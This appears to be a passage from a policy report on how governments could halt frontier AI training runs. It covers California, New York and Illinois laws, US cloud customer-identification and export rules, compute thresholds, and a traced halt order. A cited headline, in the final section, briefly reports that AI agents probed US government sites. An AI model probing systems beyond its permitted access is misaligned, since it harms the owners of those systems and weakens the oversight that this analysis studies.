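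Whether the verifiers will be independent in practice depends on who hires them. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. An auditor under that pressure may still be able to confirm the fact that a cluster has stopped work on a run, but it is much more uncomfortable to tell a client that a run is dangerous enough to stop.

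### New York and Illinois

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Carnegie report says the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York nearly enacted a stronger law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first approved it in June 2025, would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the release ban in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the bill closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and is setting up an office for frontier AI within its financial regulator. A developer that discovered a reportable accident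 on day 10 of its run would have to tell New York by day 13. That would leave 16 days to act, but the act gives the new office no power to stop the run.

Like California's law, the Illinois law requires the developer to disclose what it is doing but lets it decide for itself whether to continue. Several states with laws of this type can collect more information than one, and a company that gives them different accounts takes a risk. But passing more of these laws does not give any state the power to halt a developer's work.

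### The shutdown power proposed in November

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published the recommendations he had requested in his September order. Four outside experts had advised on them, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced two powers that no American law on frontier AI yet contains. The state would be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

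The shutdown power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which would give the state some reason to expect a shutdown order to work. This goes further than SB 1047, which required developers to have that capability but left the order to a court. However, the published description refers to models that are misbehaving, so a developer could argue that the power does not apply to a training run that has harmed nobody. The bill's drafters would have to state clearly that it does.

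A cap on self-improvement would affect development more directly, since it could limit how far a company uses AI to design and train the next model. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI research. This would be California's first requirement that companies report how they use their computers, although it would not necessarily reveal where the computers are.

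Other recommendations would fix weaknesses in SB 53. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Independent testers would examine models at every stage, including training, and the state might assign them to companies instead of letting the companies choose. A tester present during training could alert the state to a dangerous run while it could still be stopped, which none of the current reports reliably does.

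All of this still needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

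## Cloud customer identification and the power to cut off access

The EU and California place their reporting duties on the developer, the company least likely to want a halt. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company that operates them can also stop the run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, report foreigners' large training runs and close accounts on the government's instructions. The department never finalized that rule, but in November 2026 it adopted a different one requiring licenses for chips in overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies.

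### What a cloud company can see and do

A cloud company that rents out 100,000 H100 chips knows who signed the contract, which building the chips are in, and who pays the bill, which is 4.8 million dollars a day at two dollars per chip-hour. It may not be able to see what software the customer runs, especially if the customer rents whole machines, but it can measure power use and network traffic. If these measurements show thousands of chips working in step for weeks, the customer is probably training a model.

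The cloud company can end access by suspending the account or switching off the machines, which should take minutes or hours. If the developer kept its checkpoints only in the company's storage, it loses access to those too and can't simply resume elsewhere, though a careful developer will have copied them to another provider. Afterwards, the company can tell an official whether that customer is still using the machines, so the official doesn't have to rely on the developer's word.

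Cloud companies have little reason to cut off an AI developer voluntarily. They would lose a very large customer and might have to pay damages for breaking the contract. Some also own shares in the developers they serve. A legal order would at least give them a defense against the customer's claim, so it matters whether anyone has the power to issue one.

### The customer identification program

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) covers "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes machines dedicated to a single customer, so it fits how developers rent clusters.

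Each American provider would have had to write a customer identification program, often called know-your-customer or KYC. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have collected the customer's legal name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would also have collected the names of the beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. It would then have had to verify enough of this, through documents or other means, to form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The program would also have had to set out when the provider would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer it couldn't verify.

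Buying through a reseller is an obvious way to hide the final user. American resellers would have had the same duties as any other provider. Foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programs, which the American company supplying them would have had to enforce. If the American company knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

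Every year, providers would have certified their programs to Commerce. Each certification would have listed the provider's foreign resellers, given the number of foreign accounts with unverified owners, and described the tools the provider used to detect large training runs. It would also have given the name and telephone number of the person in charge of the program. That person might not have been able to end a job, but would have been a good first contact for an official looking for someone who could.

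### Reports of foreign training runs

Section 7.308 of the proposal would have required a cloud company to tell Commerce about any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for hacking. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to later notices, and Biden's Executive Order 14110 set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. The duty depended on the company's knowledge, which the proposal defined to include willful avoidance of the facts.

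The report would have been more useful for a halt than an EU notice. It had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and information about the chips. It also had to describe how the developer protected its model weights and list any serious security breaches in the previous four years. The form did not require the data center's address, but the company filing the report would normally know it. Commerce could have asked follow-up questions about national security concerns, to be answered within 15 days.

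The initial report was due 15 days after the transaction, or after the company learned of it. Commerce's first example treats a signed agreement to train a model as a reportable transaction, so a developer that booked its chips six months ahead would have been reported more than five months before the run. If the developer instead signed on 1 March and started a 29-day run the next day, the report would have been due on 16 March, about halfway through the run. When the customer rented through a foreign reseller, the American company had 30 days, so its report would have been due on 31 March, the day after the run ended.

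In another example, an American company that invests in a foreign developer, partly in cloud credits, would have had to report the transaction if it had reason to believe the developer would spend the credits on such a model. In another, a project that started small but grew during training would have become reportable once the company had reason to believe the model would meet the definition.

Providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a good program against abuse of their services, but the exemption did not cover the training reports. Nobody needed Commerce's permission to start training, and the EU's notification duty likewise requires no permission.

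### Special measures

Section 7.307 comes closest to an off switch. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit American cloud companies from opening or keeping an account for a foreign person, or impose conditions on the account. A condition could presumably have limited the number of chips a customer used. Because the order would have gone to the cloud company, it could have worked even if the developer refused to cooperate.

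The Secretary would first have needed reasonable grounds for one of two findings:

- a foreign person has a pattern of obtaining American cloud services for malicious cyber-enabled activities, or of offering services that others use for them
- a foreign jurisdiction has a significant number of people who do either of these things.

The first finding would have allowed a measure against that person, and the second a measure against anyone located in that jurisdiction.

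The phrase "malicious cyber-enabled activities" makes it difficult to use the proposal for a halt. The proposal defines these as activities, not authorized by American law, that seek to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them, which in plain terms means hacking. Training a model that might later hack somebody does not fit the definition. If a foreign developer's agents had repeatedly broken into other companies from American servers, those break-ins might fit it, though the developer could reply that it never rented the servers for that purpose. So Commerce could have learned of a dangerous training run through section 7.308 and then had no ground to stop it under section 7.307.

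The Secretary could have gotten around this by using the finding about a jurisdiction. If many hackers in a country already used American clouds, the Secretary could have closed every account there, including the developer's, but this would also have cut off many harmless businesses.

The procedure would also have been slow. Commerce could have opened an investigation on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency or a cloud company. The Commerce Secretary would then have had to consult the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary would have issued an unclassified written determination after weighing the cost to American cloud companies and to legitimate business abroad. The proposal set no deadlines for these steps. A measure could have lasted 365 days, and the Secretary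 could have extended it.

The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. The introduction gives 30 days after publication, one paragraph of the regulation makes it effective immediately, and another gives cloud companies at least 180 days before they have to act. Even 30 days is longer than the 29-day run. If the 180 days count from each determination, a developer could finish six such runs in a row before losing its account.

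Section 7.305 contains a weaker power that does mention training. If Commerce assessed a cloud company and saw a risk that the company's services would help train a foreign-owned model of this kind, it could recommend countermeasures. It could also review the transaction under its existing powers over technology deals that involve foreign adversaries. But the recommendation would not be binding, and the training run could easily finish before the review did.

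### Four kinds of customer

How much the rule would have helped depends on who was renting. Take again the 29-day run on 100,000 H100s.

A French start-up that rents openly from an American cloud company is the easiest case. The cloud company verifies the start-up's identity and reports the training run and its expected completion date to Commerce, which then knows whom to contact. But Commerce can't order the cloud company to close the account, because the start-up hasn't hacked anyone. The start-up might also avoid the report by renting from the cloud company's Irish subsidiary, since the proposal doesn't count foreign subsidiaries as American providers. The duties would then apply only if the subsidiary was reselling its parent's service.

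The rule covers a foreign buyer who uses a Delaware shell company, but that buyer is harder to catch. The provider has to identify the shell's beneficial owners, and the reporting duty applies to training "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person". But the buyer could find Americans to pose as the owners. Or five foreign investors could hold 20% each, with nobody in control, which would leave no foreign beneficial owner to verify. When a customer claims to be American, the provider only has to do reasonable due diligence. A shell company is less convincing at this scale, though, because any careful sales department will question a company with no history that wants to rent 100,000 chips for about $140 million.

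The rule exempts American developers. None of these duties apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, and special measures can only target foreigners. This is by far the largest gap, since most of the leading developers are American. Commerce could not simply have extended the rule to them, because both executive orders behind it rely mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for threats from abroad. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have put duties on cluster operators, whatever the customer's nationality.

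A developer that owns its data center has no cloud company to identify it, report it or cut it off. The rule would not have covered such a developer, whatever its nationality, although the cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would have covered its data center if it was in the United States. To stop a run in such a data center against the developer's will, the government would need a power over the developer or whoever operates the data center.

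### Objections from industry

Commerce had received 21 comments on an earlier outline in 2021 from companies and other interested parties. Some thought identity checks would fail because skilled hackers can get around them. Most respondents expected the rule to burden providers, and some warned that foreign customers would leave for foreign clouds. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security let each company design checks to suit its own risks and offered the exemption for good security practice. It still estimated that setting up the programs would take the industry about 245,000 hours, or roughly 270 hours per company.

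The worry about foreign clouds is also serious for a halt, because a developer that expects an American provider to report it can rent elsewhere if it can find enough chips. The objection about hackers matters less, because a developer that needs 100,000 chips for a month is far harder to hide than a hacker who needs one server for an afternoon.

Other comments were about privacy, particularly whether the checks would comply with European and Californian data protection law. Commerce dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers and allowed only employees who needed the records to access them. It also said that privacy law either did not protect the information or contained an exception for it, but gave few details. Providers would have kept the records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it.

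### What outlived the 2023 order

As of early December 2026, Commerce does not seem to have finalized the proposal or formally withdrawn it. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for only part of the proposal. The rest relies on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. That order appears to remain in force.

| Part of the proposal | Executive order behind it | Basis in December 2026 |
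|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by American providers | 13984 | Survives |
| Special measures | 13984 | Survives |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | 14110 | Revoked |
| Reports of large training runs | 14110 | Revoked |

Commerce could therefore still adopt the power to close accounts, but it has lost the basis for requiring reports of training runs. A president could restore that basis with a new order. Any final rule would take time to have an effect, because Commerce expected to give companies up to a year to comply with the identity checks.

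### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Trump administration has instead dealt with foreign cloud customers through export controls. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS issued an opinion in 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in a third country, a gap the administration wanted to close.

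Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a group of countries, including China, that are under an American arms embargo. BIS decides each application case by case. Systems that only recommend products or posts to users are exempt.

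Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Data centers linked into a single system count together. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips.

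Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes this as a requirement for overseas data centers to identify their end users, which is another form of the 2024 proposal's core requirement. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the license requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

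In a halt, this rule would have two advantages over special measures. First, BIS does not have to show that the customer has hacked anyone, because the rule treats access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models as a danger in itself. Second, the export control system can move quickly. BIS released the text on 16 November and it took effect on the 19th, although the industry had long expected a rule like it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

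The rule is much less useful against a run that has already started. Data centers that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they may not get more chips, but nobody switches off the chips they already have. Three consecutive 29-day runs could finish within those 90 days. The rule controls the export of chips and their transfer abroad, so it also does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States.

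### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress would give BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683; Congressional Record, 2026) on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to eeNews Europe. It would extend export controls to foreign persons who use controlled chips remotely over a network, which should include a customer in Beijing using chips in Texas. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the controls would apply only after a finding that such use could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy. A dangerous training run could meet that test even if the developer had never hacked anyone.

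The Senate has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins reported that the House bill was waiting for the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) described it as still moving through Congress at the end of July. In mid-November, ABC News listed it only as having passed the House. There is also a Senate version, S. 3519. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by IAPS, a think tank that supports the legislation, criticizes the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure as too narrow.

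The bill also matters for the November rule. When the senators introduced their version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) stated that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access to chips. BIS has tried to avoid this problem by licensing the chips rather than the rental, but a data center owner could argue in court that the effect is the same. Passing the bill would largely settle the question. Cloud companies would then have to adjust their compliance systems, which they built on the assumption that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

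A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, introduced by two House members in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a story by the news agency IANS. It could produce an occasional warning, but a company that preferred to keep its customer could stay silent. Both bills deal with foreign users, so an American cloud company would still have no duty to report an American developer's run, and Commerce would have no new power to make the company stop the run.

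## Which training runs the rules would catch, and when

A report can help halt a training run only if the rule covers that run and the report arrives before the run ends. The EU's notification duty, the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 and California's SB 53 differ on both points. The US cloud proposal, which had a 15-day deadline, would have worked much like the EU duty, but only for foreign customers.

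### How much warning each rule gives

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

At this rate, 10^25 operations take 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. Ten times as many, 10^26, take about 29 days. The time left when a report arrives is then

warning = lead time + length of the run − reporting delay.

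The lead time is the time between a firm plan and the start of training, and the reporting delay is the time between the firm plan and the report. If the reporting delay is longer than the lead time plus the length of the training run, the report arrives after the run has ended.

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within 14 days of when it can reasonably foresee crossing the threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). If a developer plans a 29-day run 180 days before it starts, it must notify the Commission at least 180 + 29 − 14 = 195 days before the run ends. If the developer decides the day before the start, that minimum falls to 16 days.

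The BIS proposal would have required quarterly notices, so a notice could have come up to 92 days after a company planned a run. Notice of a 29-day run would have been certain to arrive before the run ended only if the company had planned it more than 63 days ahead. The six-month outlook in the Federal Register text would have made up for this delay when companies planned well ahead. A run planned a year in advance would have appeared in a notice three to six months before it started.

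A developer can wait until it deploys a model to publish the transparency report California requires, according to the National Law Review. The reporting delay then includes the lead time, the training run and any testing afterwards. The lead time and run length cancel out, leaving a warning time of minus the testing period, which means the report arrives that long after the run ends. Planning earlier or training for longer doesn't change this. The same is true of any duty that begins with a finished model, but if the duty begins with a plan, each extra day of planning adds a day of warning.

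The table shows how late a developer could lawfully report if it settles its plan the day before training starts, intends the model for the EU market, and is subject to American and Californian law.

| Size of the run | Length | EU notice | BIS proposal | California's transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 10^25 | 3 days | 10 days after the end | Not covered | Not covered |
| 5 × 10^25 | 14.5 days | 1.5 days before the end | Not covered | Not covered |
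| Just over 10^26 | 29 days | 16 days before the end | Up to 62 days after the end | At release |

On this cluster, a last-minute run of less than about 4.5 × 10^25 operations can finish before the EU notice is due. Larger clusters could finish larger runs in that time. A forum commenter credited Anthropic with one gigawatt of capacity for 2026, which would power about a million H100s. A developer that could put all of them on a single run would complete 10^26 operations in three days, so even a run of that size could finish before the two-week deadline.

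A duty based on plans is harder to enforce because a plan is harder to prove than a release. A developer can say that it was still undecided, and an official would need chip reservations or internal emails to show otherwise. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, to consider both whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this.

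### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations comes from the article Kaplan published on 4 December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, he also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. His reason is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

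Anthropic did not say which models were below the line, and "most" could exclude its largest ones. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that several Opus models fall below 10^26 operations and that the larger Mythos and Fable models may not. He also reasoned that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer could now train an equally capable model with 10^26. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on prices and hardware, but it is hard to dispute that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability.

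According to the disclosure, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the 10^26 threshold that two of the rules use. BIS would have received no notice of the training runs behind them. In California, they are not frontier models, so they need no transparency report, and an accident involving one of them does not count as a critical safety incident.

Anthropic may have trained other models above the threshold, but that makes little difference to whether it must report on a smaller new one. Under SB 53, a company that "has trained" one frontier model counts as a frontier developer, with no time limit, but the reports cover only frontier models. The EU also judges each model separately, though the Commission can designate one below the threshold.

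The EU's threshold of 10^25 has held up better. Anthropic said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26, but its frontier models probably still used more than a tenth of that, which would put them above the EU's threshold. This margin will not last forever. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold every year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 today would take 10^25 in about a year and a half.

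The rules also differ on training in stages. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and later decides, on two separate occasions, to train it further, using 2.5 × 10^25 operations each time, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

| | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far | 6 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| EU | Notice | Apparently no new notice | Apparently no new notice |
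| BIS proposal | No notice | No notice | No notice, unless BIS added the runs together |
| California | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model | Frontier model, with a report at release |

If the developer had intended all three runs from the start, California would have treated it as a frontier developer from the first day. Cases like this may be common. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably continuing to pretrain existing models.

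### Lowering the threshold

The simplest remedy is to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. Anthropic has called for this change for large developers since June 2026, according to 机器之心. In October, a draft federal bill with the lower threshold was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attributed the bill to Anthropic and said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

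Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued 10^25 is about 100 times below the leading models, and that the cost of compliance would give richer laboratories an advantage over small developers. Four days later, Kaplan's article made the first claim look wrong for most of Anthropic's models. If most models were under 10^26, the average could be 10^27 only if a few were enormous.

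The worry that the rules would catch small companies is more serious. At two dollars per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about 14 million dollars. Plenty of start-ups can raise that much, and the price will fall as chips improve. A revenue test like California's would exempt them, but it would also exempt rich laboratories that have no sales yet.

Lowering the threshold doesn't fix the timing of reports, and could make it look worse, because it adds shorter runs. On the cluster described above, the shortest of these last three days. A legislature that chose a threshold of 10^25 would need to require notice before training starts, or many of the new reports would describe runs that had already finished.

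### Covering the developer instead of the run

A rule could instead apply to companies that do a lot of AI research, regardless of the size of any one run. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a ballot initiative that would create a state commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain scale thresholds. The Governor of California's November recommendations also include baseline standards for all AI companies.

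Basing the rule on a company's revenue or spending removes the incentive to split a training run into pieces or keep it just under a compute threshold. Officials would also know in advance which companies to watch. But the rule would miss a newcomer until its accounts showed enough revenue or spending, and a group of companies could put a project in a small affiliate unless the rule counted them together. A large developer also runs many experiments. If it had to report all of them, officials could easily miss the important run, so the rule would probably still need some compute threshold.

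*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company account for all its compute. The company would record each job's chip-hours and purpose, such as research or serving customers, in a database and publish the totals. In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute for research on new capabilities when it isn't trying to slow down, and 20% when it is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing how a company allocates its compute, along with how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents.

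A full account of a company's computing use would include the experiments and reinforcement learning that a count of single large runs can miss. But it depends on honest labels, and Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, that would still leave 60,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^26 operations in 48 days. An account of past use also doesn't give advance notice of a run unless the company has to include its plans.

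### Testing capabilities

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, but measuring capability directly usually requires a trained model. A rule based on capability tests would therefore have the same problem as California's transparency report, which comes only after training.

Pretraining loss is a partial exception. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a developer can measure it during pretraining. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to 机器之心, his reasons for using loss are that it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

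Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he opposes using loss alone as a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The scores below are from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
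| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The first three models have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference in their scores. Developers can also easily manipulate loss by changing the last part of pretraining so that the figure looks worse without hurting the finished product. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs to use more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be riskier.

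A capability index is harder to fake, because a developer that wants a low score has to make its product worse or lie about it. But the index is measured after most of the training is done, and this can be long before release. Anthropic's strongest model in November scored 186.3, well above the 179.4 of its best public model, and the company was already using it internally. A test required only at release would not yet have applied to it. California's advisers recommend independent testing during training, which would deal with this if the testers saw checkpoints often enough.

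### Reporting clusters instead of runs

A cluster has to exist before anyone can train on it, and it remains after training ends. The BIS proposal would have required companies to report large clusters they planned to acquire within six months, even if they kept every training run below 10^26 operations.

The cluster in the example has a peak speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second. The reporting threshold in the Federal Register is "greater than" 10^20, so the owner would not have had to report the cluster until adding one more chip. The text also doesn't specify how long the numbers in each operation are. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so if 8-bit operations count, just over 50,000 H100s would have been enough. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoids this problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the length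 of the numbers.

Better algorithms also make cluster thresholds outdated, though more slowly, because a developer can use a large cluster for many small runs. The threshold would have to be 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, to find the clusters that can perform 10^25 operations in a month. If all of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were H100s, they would make up at most about 2,000 clusters of that size. A government office could manage a list of that length, even if many of the clusters are abroad.

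A cluster report doesn't reveal what the machines are doing. Most large clusters serve customers at least part of the time, and an official can't tell from an address whether a dangerous run is about to start. Developers could also divide a run among several sites, each below the threshold. Cluster reports would therefore work best alongside notices of planned runs, and officials could use the list of clusters to check whether the notices are complete. Cluster reports are still the most promising of the four remedies for finding a run that a developer doesn't want to disclose, because a different company may own the cluster and the report doesn't depend on a guess about how capable the model will be.

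### Who can update the thresholds

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have used its power to change the 10^25 threshold. It could more easily change how it wants providers to count compute, by revising its guidelines. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may revise them in response to experience, new technology or court rulings.

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions as needed. The department used this power only in the draft BIS rule, which never took effect.

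California has the weakest power of the three. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The California Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed that power and told the Department of Technology to make recommendations every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first set as due by 1 January 2027, and it does not appear to have come out yet. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article.

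The California Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, to the extent that fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure, but only the legislature could put it into the law.

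## A halt order traced through the existing rules

In this thought experiment, the US government and the European Commission decide on Monday 7 December 2026 that all training runs above 10^26 operations must stop by 14 December and stay stopped for six months, until 14 June 2027. Both are willing to use every power they have. This is a large assumption about the US government, because President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Politics aside, the question is how far existing rules and powers would let them carry out the order.

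Three hypothetical training runs show where the existing reporting rules help. Each started on 16 November, uses 100,000 H100 chips and is planned to take 2 × 10^26 operations in total, so it should finish after 58 days, in mid-January.

- **The rented run:** an American developer rents chips in Texas from an American cloud company and plans to sell the model in Europe.
- **The in-house run:** another American developer uses its own data center to train a research model for its own staff.
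- **The Chinese run:** a Chinese company trains in China on chips it already owns.

On the morning of 14 December, each run will have done 28 days of work, or about 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold of 10^26. An order against runs that have already exceeded the threshold would stop none of them. The order has to cover runs whose planned total exceeds the threshold, and it has to count all stages of training toward that total so that a developer can't call the second half a new run.

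In the grades below, a function is present if officials could perform it for all three runs by the deadline. It is partial if they could perform it for only some runs or perform only part of it, and absent if they would have to create the means from scratch.

### Knowing about the runs

The Commission has the only official file that would help carry out the halt order. Every notice under the AI Act gives the model's estimated compute, so the Commission's staff could pick out the models above 10^26 floating-point operations in an afternoon. The model from the rented run should be among them. But the notices don't include schedules, so the list would mix models in training with models that are finished or planned. The Commission would have to ask each provider which models are in training, using its power to request information.

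The Americans might not get to see the list, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have an arrangement that protects it. If they have none, the simplest solution is for the companies to agree to share the information, but a reluctant company would not agree.

The US government has no current list of its own. Its 2024 survey of developers is almost three years old, and the voluntary reviews it has arranged since then mostly concern models close to release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still demand answers under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, by subpoena if necessary. The first survey took 88 days to go out, but BIS could send a short list of questions to a dozen companies in a day or two if the president insisted. Officials would most likely learn of the in-house run this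 way, because its developer has a reasonable legal case for not notifying the Commission. California could pass on the reports it receives, but developers don't have to mention a run in progress in any of them.

Neither government would learn of the Chinese run through these rules unless the company intended the model for Europe. Officials would therefore have only partial information, and they would get most of what they learned within the week by asking questions after deciding on a halt.

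### Finding the machines and the people

No rule in force requires a company to register a cluster's location or to name someone who can end a job. Biden's revoked order would have supplied the location, and the unfinished cloud proposal a contact at the cloud company.

The gap is less serious than it looks at this scale, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts, enough to make it one of the largest customers of any local electricity supplier. Officials could also start from Epoch AI's work on who owns the world's chips. They would probably need only a week of telephone calls and a few subpoenas to find most American sites big enough for one of these runs.

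It would be harder for officials to find out which site houses which run. They have powers to ask, and a developer with five large data centers could quickly name the right one, but officials have no records to check the answer against. The existing rules therefore also cover this step only in part. Intelligence agencies would have to locate the Chinese run.

### Authority to give the order

Barnett and Scher left open whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which powers. Holding the office would not be enough. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An order to AI companies would face the same objection, so government lawyers would look for a statute that authorizes it.

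**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The threat behind the emergency must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The president could use the act to forbid American companies to supply or serve the Chinese developer. The act fits the other two runs badly because their developers are American. The government could argue that AI is a worldwide danger, or that these developers have foreign shareholders, but a judge would probably conclude that the danger from a data center in Texas is domestic.

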